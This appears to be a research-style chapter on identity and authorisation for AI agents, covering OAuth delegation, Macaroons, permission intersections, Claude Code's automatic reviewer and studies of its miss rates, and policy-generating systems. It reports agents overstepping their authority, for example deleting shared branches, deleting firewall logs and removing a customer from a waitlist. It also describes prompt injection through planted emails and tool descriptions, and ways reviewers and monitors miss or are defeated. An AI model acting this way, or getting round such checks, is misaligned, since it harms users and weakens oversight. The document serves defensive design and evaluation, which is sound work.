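Companies already have ways to pass limited authority between programs. The most common is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to her account without sharing her password. She approves the request at an authorisation server, which issues the application an access token. The token lists *scopes*, broad permissions such as reading a repository or sending mail.

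An access token may identify the developer and the application she approved, but an application can run many agents. OAuth token exchange lets a program trade the user's token and the agent's token for a new one that identifies both. The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "developer",
  "act":   { "sub": "test-fixing-agent" },
  "aud":   "code-repository",
  "scope": "push-branch",
  "exp":   1791380400
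}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, `act` is the agent, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires. The repository can now log the push as the agent's work on the developer's behalf. Token exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user. Impersonation loses the main benefit, because services again can't distinguish the developer from her agent.

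If the agent passes work to another agent, a further exchange can add that agent and keep the earlier one in the record. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors only as information. A long chain of names therefore helps an investigator, but any narrowing of rights has to come from the scopes.

Zhou and Zhang group such schemes under authenticated delegation, which uses identity protocols to link a user, an agent and a set of permissions. They note that a delegation record only supports a decision, and the service still has to enforce the limits. SAGA, one of the systems they survey, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of each later request. This separation addresses the fault NVIDIA found most often.

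OAuth also underlies authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which harnesses find and call tools offered by programs called MCP servers. Before a harness uses a protected server, it obtains an OAuth token issued for that server. The server must reject tokens meant for other services, which limits the use of a stolen token. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, cover authentication and coarse scopes but not individual operations. A scope may let the developer's agent push to the repository without limiting it to a new branch, so the server or a gateway has to check the branch name.

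### Identities for programs and tools

OAuth usually starts with a person logging in, but a program running in a data centre may have nobody to do that. SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to such programs, which it calls workloads. Software on the machine checks facts about a running process, such as its user account or container, and issues a short-lived certificate with a name like `spiffe://company.example/agents/test-fixer`. The program doesn't need a password stored in a file, and a stolen certificate soon expires.

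On a laptop, this works only if the machine can distinguish the agent from the developer's other programs. It may not be able to if the agent runs under the developer's account. OpenAI created separate Windows accounts for Codex's firewall rules, and a workload identity system could also use those accounts to verify the agent.

A workload identity shows which program is running, and the Australian Signals Directorate would also require agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Neither check detects planted instructions in what the model has read, because an agent following them still runs the right code under its usual name. In one scenario from the Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because the agent carried out every step under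 its trusted identity.

Tools need identities too, because a model chooses them by name and description. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a trusted tool. ETDI, an extension to MCP, has providers sign each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool requires. A harness can then reject imitations and detect when a definition changes.

But the signature covers the definition, and a tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name or arguments. A trusted publisher can also release malicious code. *aiAuthZ* cites postmark-mcp, a package that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to steal email. A signature could have confirmed who published that release, but not that it was safe. The missing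 protection was a limit on where the tool could send data.

### Credentials that can only shrink

An agent that splits its work among several helpers shouldn't have to give each of them everything it holds. A Macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the service that issued it. The service starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*, and computes

*σ*₀ = HMAC(*k*; *id*).

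To add a restriction *c*₁, the holder uses the existing tag as the key:

*σ*₁ = HMAC(*σ*₀; *c*₁).

Suppose the developer's agent has a token for pushing to one repository and delegates the push to a helper. The agent adds the restrictions "branch names beginning with `fix-`" and "expires at 15:00", then gives the helper only the final tag and the list of restrictions. The service holds *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request meets every restriction. The helper can add restrictions but can't remove any, because that would require recovering an earlier tag from a later one, which HMAC makes infeasible.

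The protection fails if the helper can find the original token. For example, if both agents work in the folder where that token is stored, the helper can use it instead of its own narrower one. Narrowing also applies to each token separately, so two helpers that are each allowed one purchase can together make two when the user wanted only one. Enforcing a shared limit requires a record that both helpers update.

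Signed delegation still depends on a correct first grant of permissions, as Progent does. Among the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, CAPMAS uses Macaroons and picks the permissions whose meaning best fits the task, while the Agent Identity Protocol ties signed authority to particular calls. If a model picks the permissions, it may pick too many, and the cryptography only prevents anyone further down the chain from adding more.

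### The intersection of three sets of rights

Let *U* be what the user may do, *A* what the company lets this agent do, and *T* what the user has granted for the present task. The agent's effective permission is

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

The set *U* prevents a contractor from using an agent to reach data she can't reach herself. *A* limits the agent even when an administrator is instructing it, and *T* prevents the agent from using rights that belong to another job.

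Suppose the developer's company also uses its coding agent for scheduled database clean-ups, so the agent's own rights include deleting production rows. The six requests then come out as follows:

| Request | Developer's rights | Agent's rights | Task grant | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Install a package | any package | approved packages | approved packages | approved packages |
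| Run a command as administrator | yes | no | no | no |
| Delete production rows | yes | yes | no | no |
| Push a branch | her team's repositories | every repository | a new branch in one repository | a new branch in one repository |
| Edit its own permission file | yes | no | no | no |

Both the developer and the agent have permission to delete production rows, so only the task grant prevents the deletion. If the developer writes "do whatever it takes" and her software turns that into a grant of every permission, *T* no longer restricts the agent, and the deletion goes through.

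ServiceNow, whose software runs office and IT workflows for companies, applies a similar intersection to user roles, which give users their rights. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* distinguishes who may start an agent, which an ACL controls, from what the agent may do once it is running. An agent can run as a *dynamic user*, with the roles of the person who started it. *Role masking* then limits the agent to the roles that are also on its permitted list.

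ServiceNow applies the masks in sequence to the workflow, the agent and certain kinds of tool. At each level, it first checks whether the remaining roles are enough to start the next component. Suppose a user can read incident reports, edit them and view payroll. The workflow's mask permits reading and editing reports. The agent's mask permits reading reports and viewing payroll. The agent can then only read reports, because the workflow's mask has removed payroll access and the agent's own mask removes editing.

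In ServiceNow, an agent can instead run as an *AI user*, a fixed account with its own roles. Masking doesn't apply to this account, so the agent gets all of its roles no matter who starts it. The agent can therefore have roles that its human user lacks, which makes the ACL on who may start it the main protection. Administrators who choose this option should give the account very few roles.

### Should an agent be a principal in its own right?

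ServiceNow's two options reflect a dispute that Anthropic has left open. The Australian Signals Directorate wants developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. The best argument for this is that if an agent misbehaves, an administrator can withdraw its credentials without interrupting its user, and can tell from the logs which deletions were the agent's and which were the user's. Anthropic gets part of this benefit in Claude Cowork, where it can revoke a session's limited token without revoking the user's own. A separate identity also suits work that starts when nobody is logged in, such as responding to the night-time incidents that can leave Microsoft's agents with no authority.

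Treating the agent as an extension of its user instead ensures that it can never do more than she can. When an agent has standing rights of its own, anyone who can instruct it can use those rights, as with the update agent that deleted the firewall logs. The company also has to define those rights, review them and remember to remove them when the agent is retired. If the agent acts as an extension of its user, the existing access lists apply unchanged, and responsibility stays with the person who gave the task. But an agent that inherits all of her rights can also delete her production data.

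Combining the two approaches keeps most of the advantages of each. The agent has its own identity for logging and revocation, but when it works for somebody, it can use only the rights that they both have. Token exchange can put both names in one token. This is the most convincing arrangement for the developer's agent, though every service has to understand tokens with two names, and many older ones recognize only user accounts. Scheduled work needs separate treatment. Its owner can sign a narrow grant in advance with an expiry date, or the company can give the agent a few rights of its own and strictly limit who may instruct it.

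Even with a mixture, engineers must decide what counts as one agent. In its 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards institute NIST asks whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The developer might run the same agent on three tasks at once and switch it to a new model next month. A single permanent identity would mix the three tasks in the logs. If each task got a new identity instead, administrators would have no lasting name to put on an access list. A company could avoid both problems by registering the agent and its owner permanently and issuing each task a short-lived credential linked to that registration.

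### Official guidance and standards

The six-agency guidance is the most specific official advice so far. Under it, organisations should keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. Agents should prove their identity before every privileged call, and their credentials should expire when the job is done. They should delegate authority without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and there is a record of who gave what to whom.

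Requiring fresh proof addresses a flaw that the guidance illustrates with a customer-support agent. The system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later takes over one of the agent's components can still use the old approval to reach sensitive account functions. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same warning about relying on remembered access decisions.

The guidance isn't binding, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited it in August 2026 after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency pointed to the guidance's warning about agents that find unintended ways to reach a goal. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. If the assistant was using its user's own account, the booking system also lacked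 a basic check to stop one customer's account from changing another customer's place on the waiting list.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports that the February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a project to demonstrate agent identity. But NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, presents a demonstration as only one possible outcome. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) NIST has released a summary of the comments and still accepts feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet produced a draft project description. For now, companies that want a standard way to identify agents will have to combine OAuth, SPIFFE and similar systems themselves.

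OWASP is a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. The document is a list of risks rather than a technical standard, and two of its entries concern identity. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* summarizes ASI03 as covering agents that gain privileges or impersonate one another through cached credentials, inherited roles and loosely scoped delegation, and ASI07 as covering messages between agents that lack encryption, authentication or checks on their meaning.

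The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action, even when the agent's identity and permissions are valid. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

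## Approval of single actions by people and by models

An approver can consider what the user meant, which no access control list records. Suppose an agent asks to delete every order from before 2020 in the production database. This is correct if the developer asked it to clear out old orders, but disastrous if she asked it to fix a failing test. The command, the target and her permissions are the same in both cases, so a fixed rule based on them can't distinguish the two. Rules written for each task can, but only if someone works out beforehand what the task covers.

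Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user wanted something deleted but it was unclear what. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared repository, though the user may have meant only the copies on their laptop. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

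People also find it hard to judge whether an action is authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorised. They reached a clear majority on only 78 and answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings.

### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that they gave each one less attention as they saw more of them. It calls this approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

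Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The comparison is rough because a plan gives the user more to disagree with, but it suggests that people will refuse an agent when the decision seems worth their time. The high approval rate for individual actions doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

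Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. To interrupt, a user must first notice that the agent is doing something wrong, which takes too long to stop a deletion that finishes in a second.

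### The August 2026 experiment

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

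The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

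Anthropic was testing its own product, and the set-up may have favoured it. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database is at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about requests whose danger depends on the user's intentions. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the product refused in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and it undermines the assumption that human approval is a reliable safeguard.

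Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm, which includes deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the manually approved sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the automatic reviewer did.

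### How the automatic reviewer works

The reviewer belongs to a setting called auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview for teams. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when a developer works in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, although administrators can turn it off. A tool call goes through these steps:

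1. Claude Code applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, but sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any program.
2. Read-only actions and some other routine ones run without review.
3. Most other calls go to the reviewer, a separate model. Its first stage answers only yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it sees no danger, the call runs.
4. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
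5. If the second stage also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, without trying to get round the block.

After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. When Claude Code runs unattended, it skips the blocked action and continues with other work. It also refuses an action if the reviewer fails to give a verdict, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

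The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because attackers are most likely to plant instructions there. As a result, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

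Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The reviewer treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. To let the agent force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a branch, the user must name the branch as well as the action, and this permission normally covers one action. The user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which the reviewer enforces until the user lifts them. But Claude Code may drop that message when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

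For the failing test, the default rules allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists and to push to the repository it is working in. Running the tests should also pass review. Becoming an administrator has nothing to do with the request, so the reviewer has good reason to block it. Deleting production rows should also fail review unless the user's message names them. An edit to the agent's permission file goes to the reviewer even if the user has written a rule allowing it. This is more lenient than NVIDIA's advice that only the user should make such edits.

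### The reviewer's error rates

Anthropic measured two kinds of error on three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user would approve. These came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The third contained attempts to send out data, which Anthropic generated.

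| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Attempts to send out data missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms, but it can only add to the misses, because it never sees a call that the first stage allowed. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the first stage misses, and *m*₂ the share of the remaining ones that the second stage releases. The total miss rate is

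*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

For overeager actions, *m*₁ is 6.6% and *m* is 17%, so the second stage released about 11% of the dangerous actions the first had flagged. Anthropic accepted this in return for far fewer interruptions.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the result may be better than it would be on new cases.

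In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests about managing software and servers. Each request had a clear goal, but they deliberately left the target, the extent of the change or the level of risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some actions never reached the reviewer, but even among the 160 it judged, it missed 70.3% of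 those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

The 17% and the 81% can both be right, because a miss rate depends on the mix of cases. Let *a* be the share of dangerous actions whose authorisation is ambiguous. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − *a*) × miss rate on clear cases + *a* × miss rate on ambiguous cases.

Ji and colleagues built their test so that every case was ambiguous, which makes *a* equal to 1. In Anthropic's sample, the value of *a* depended on its employees' work, and the sample left out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues say their result measures a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Their result dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information and more rules.

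Even so, the result weakens the case for automatic approval, because the reviewer did worst on requests whose acceptability depends on what the user meant. Judging each action as it comes up is supposed to succeed on these requests where fixed rules fail.

When a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask the user to clarify it. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first. However, Anthropic says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A developer who wants Claude to ask questions has to say so in her request or switch to another mode.

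### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer can also misjudge what a command will do, even after understanding what the user wants. For example, `make clean` is meant to remove old build files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and gives a model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

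The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged files. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | none |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
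| The same, with effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious approver can prevent most of the harm without seeing any effects, but it also blocks most of the safe commands. When Wu, Chen and colleagues ran Anthropic's auto mode with other companies' models, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, their own system, 6.9% did. The 62.7% figure doesn't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because it comes from runs with substitute models.

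Caper can't fully rehearse actions that affect other machines. Restoring a snapshot undoes changes inside the container, but not a deletion in a database on another machine. With the network off, Caper would report that the agent's script had tried to connect to the production database, but not which rows it would have deleted. The test didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to deceive it.

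Anthropic has made a smaller change of the same kind. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks for such work and tells the reviewer whether there is any. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private.

### One layer among several

With prompt injection, someone is deliberately trying to defeat the reviewer. Anthropic hides tool results from the reviewer, scans them for planted instructions, and warns the agent when it finds any. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples,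 and changes made in response cut the reviewer's miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%.

Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes a later demonstration in which a security researcher defeated auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

Anthropic says that protection based on models "can't stand alone", and doesn't claim that the reviewer can replace a sandbox. At launch, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Its later advice is less strict. *Choose a permission mode* lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", and describes a sandbox or container as additional protection. Auto mode is now the default, so many people will use it without a sandbox or container.

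Whether the reviewer makes a developer safer depends on how she handled approval prompts before. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for someone who skipped every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for someone who read each one carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful, at least when they receive dozens of prompts.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. In auto mode, the developer can do this by setting an ask rule for the few commands that matter most, such as those that reach the production database. She would then see a prompt occasionally instead of every few minutes, and would be more likely to read it. The rule matches only commands written in the form she specified, so the agent's database account should also lack permission to delete data.

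## Whether the rules can be written in advance

A developer who wants an approval prompt for the few commands that matter most has to identify them before the agent starts. Every rule on actions or assets requires the same foresight, and advocates of these controls disagree about whether anyone has it. OpenAI rejected one of Windows's built-in sandboxes for Codex because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance. Some engineers think a short list of forbidden commands is enough. Others would list what the agent may do and block everything else, or have software generate new rules for each task.

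### Forbidden commands and permitted ones

The case for a denylist is that a few commands are wrong for almost every task. A developer can forbid administrator commands and edits to the permission file, for example, without knowing how the agent will do its task. The rules are quick to write, easy to read, and take little compute to check. They also apply regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says that if a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code stops showing that tool to the model.

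A rule names a command, but the developer cares about an effect that other commands can also produce. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule intended to limit a download program to GitHub addresses. The pattern fails to match if the command has an extra option before the address, uses a different protocol, follows a redirect or keeps the address in a variable.

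An allowlist of commands also matches text, but it fails safe because a command it misses doesn't run unchecked. Claude Code's matching is similarly cautious. If a command begins by setting an unfamiliar variable, deny rules still apply to it but allow rules don't. Allow rules can still be far too broad. Some development tools run whatever command follows their name, so a rule that allows one of these tools lets the agent run any command through it.

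*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) compared simple versions of both lists. An agent attempted 20 tasks involving files and email on a Linux machine, such as backing up important files or removing duplicates. With no policy, it completed 14.0 tasks on average over five trials. It completed 12.2 under a permissive policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a restrictive policy that forbade every change, because every task required it to write something.

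The permissive policy let the agent do most of its work but didn't stop a misuse the researchers had planted. One email in the mailbox asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Forwarding them is right if the user has asked the agent to carry out the urgent requests in her mail, but wrong if she has only asked it to sort the mail into categories. Any fixed rule about forwarding gets one of these cases wrong. The read-only agent's zero is weaker evidence against allowlists than it looks, because nobody would give such an agent a job that involves writing. An allowlist that named a few writable folders might have done much better.

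Fixed rules can also miss unsafe requests that look acceptable in isolation. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, tested a prototype for managing cloud servers in which the policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe requests. A further check caught the other 7% by comparing each request with the model's stated reasons and the context it had seen. These are the designers' results on their own benchmark, but on a busy system, rules that missed 7% of unsafe requests would let many through.

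### Deriving rules from the task

Progent has a model write new rules for each request. Three other systems also generate permissions, one from the user's request, one from the agent's plan, and one from a tool's source code.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a policy for each request. The model receives the request, documentation for the tools, and *trusted context*, which is information that the agent's developer believes an attacker can't control. In the prototype, this included the date, the user's name, email addresses and email categories, and the names of the user's files and folders, but not the contents of any email or file. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. An ordinary program then checks every proposed action against the policy. If the program refuses an action,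 it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try something else.

In a published example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains the word "urgent". These conditions show how hard it is to turn an intention into a pattern. A reply to a message headed "Server down" would fail the subject condition, although Alice may want it sent. The sender condition accepts any name containing "alice", which is looser than the model's stated reason for it. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated, to catch such differences.

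MiniScope starts from the agent's plan. It is for agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack, where OAuth scopes determine which operations a program may call. As Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe it, the system works as follows:

1. It reads each service's public documentation and records which operations every scope permits. If one scope permits everything another does and more, it ranks the first as broader.
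2. The agent, which MiniScope doesn't trust, submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan.
4. If the agent doesn't yet have all of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user to grant the missing ones once, for the session or permanently.
5. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and checks each call before passing it on.

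Let *c*(*s*) be the cost of scope *s*, which Zhu and colleagues base on the number of operations it permits. The solver chooses the set *X* that minimises

Σ *c*(*s*), summed over every scope *s* in *X*,

subject to at least one scope in *X* permitting each call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always work. If one call needs a broad scope that also covers a second call, a separate scope for the second call is redundant. Such overlaps are common: 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

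The formula can favor an overly broad scope because it counts an operation twice when two narrower scopes share it. Suppose two narrow scopes permit three operations each and have two in common, so together they permit four. A broader scope permits those four and one more. If each scope is weighted by its number of operations, the narrow pair totals 3 + 3 = 6 and the broad scope totals 5. The solver would then choose the broad scope and grant an operation that the plan doesn't need.

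*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) starts from the code of a tool. An MCP server on a laptop often runs with all the permissions of the person who installed it, even if it only fetches web pages. *AgentBound* adapts Android's permission system, in which an app has to declare which parts of the phone it uses. Each server comes with a list of the general permissions it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows these to specific ones, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. A container blocks everything else.

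Developers could write these lists by hand, but AgentBound can also draft them. One model reads the server's code and documentation and writes five drafts. A second model merges them and can check the code again, which mostly removes permissions the server doesn't need. The developer then reviews the result.

### What the tests measured

The three systems did different jobs on different data, so their results don't rank them.

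| | Conseca | MiniScope | AgentBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 20 hand-written tasks | About 2,600 generated requests for ten real services | 296 popular tool servers, with a manual check of 48 |
| Accuracy or surplus | Refused the planted forwarding request except in the task that called for it | Language models doing the solver's job permitted 3% to 119% more operations on average | 28 of 48 lists fully correct, with 6 surplus permissions in the rest |
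| Legitimate work lost | Completed tasks fell from 14.0 to 12.0 | Not measured as lost tasks; users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests | Not measured as lost tasks; the lists omitted 23 permissions |

Conseca has the most useful result, because the agent completed almost as many tasks with it as with the permissive denylist, and it also refused the planted request. The agent still failed one in seven of the tasks it could do without a policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the policy refused steps the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and that their simple agent then got stuck. They explain the permissive denylist's failures the same way, which is odd because that policy was supposed to forbid only deletion. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a newer model might work around refusals more easily. The test also used only one kind of planted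 request, which is too few to estimate how often the policies would fail.

MiniScope has zero surplus by definition, because Zhu and colleagues used its solver's answer as the standard. Their comparison is better evidence that language models are poor at choosing scopes. Given the full table of operations and scopes, GPT-5 chose scopes that permitted 12% more operations than the solver's in tasks spanning several services. The open model Qwen3-30B permitted more than twice as many. The models did worst where a service's scopes were deeply nested or had misleading names. In Outlook, for example, the scope for reading and writing mail doesn't include everything in the scope for reading mail, despite its name.

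The solver also found surplus permissions in products already in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, which needed 32 operations, but it requested scopes that permitted 50, including some that change or delete mail. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

The MiniScope paper argues that the system doesn't interfere with ordinary tasks because the permissions always cover the plan. However, the user has to confirm new permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, how often this happened depended on how cautious the simulated user was. One simulated user, played by a language model, had to confirm a quarter as often as if MiniScope had asked about each operation separately.

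AgentBound reports that 80.9% of the generated lists were correct. Bühler and colleagues sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. The figure matches 17 acceptances out of the 21 cases that the developers settled, so a few more replies could have changed it substantially. It could also be biased if developers' opinions of the lists affected whether they replied.

The manual check is more reliable. Two of the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and the generated lists agreed with theirs on 96.4% of individual permissions. But most servers need only a few permissions, so much of that agreement is on permissions that both lists rightly left out. A server works as intended only if its whole list is right, and 28 of the 48 lists were. The 23 missing permissions matter most to users, because the container blocks anything the list omits, and the server may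 fail in the middle of a task until somebody corrects the list.

AgentBound then stopped all nine test attacks that had to reach a resource outside the server's permissions, including one in which a maps server tried to contact an address it had no reason to use. AgentBound couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the permissions, such as one that used instructions in a tool description to try to make the agent change the recipient of payments made with another tool.

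### Models that write their own limits

Asking a model to write the rules is somewhat circular, since developers want rules because a model can make mistakes or follow a stranger's instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes this objection to Conseca, arguing that the design assumes the policy-writing model is safe and that this assumption undermines its guarantees.

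Restricting what the policy-writing model reads answers part of the objection. Conseca's policy writer never sees the body of an email, so an instruction planted there can't loosen the policy. The instruction may still persuade the agent, but the policy is already written, and the program that enforces it doesn't read emails either. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. Its harness predicts which permissions a task will need before any repository text or tool output is available. For the whole task, neither the agent nor any helpers it starts can exceed those permissions.

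The protection depends on correctly choosing which information to trust. Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, but an attacker who can put a file on the machine can choose its name. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain instructions. Trusting less information makes the policy safer but vaguer. For example, if the policy writer can't see the addresses of Alice's teammates, it may have to let the agent send mail to anyone at her company.

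Some requests can't be turned into a policy this way. If Alice says "do what my manager's email asks", the actions she wants are in a message that the policy writer isn't allowed to read. The developer's request has a milder form of the problem, since the files that need changing depend on code the agent hasn't yet opened. A cautious policy will block some of the work, and a generous one will permit more than the task needs. To deal with this, Progent lets the policy change during the task and requires approval for any expansion.

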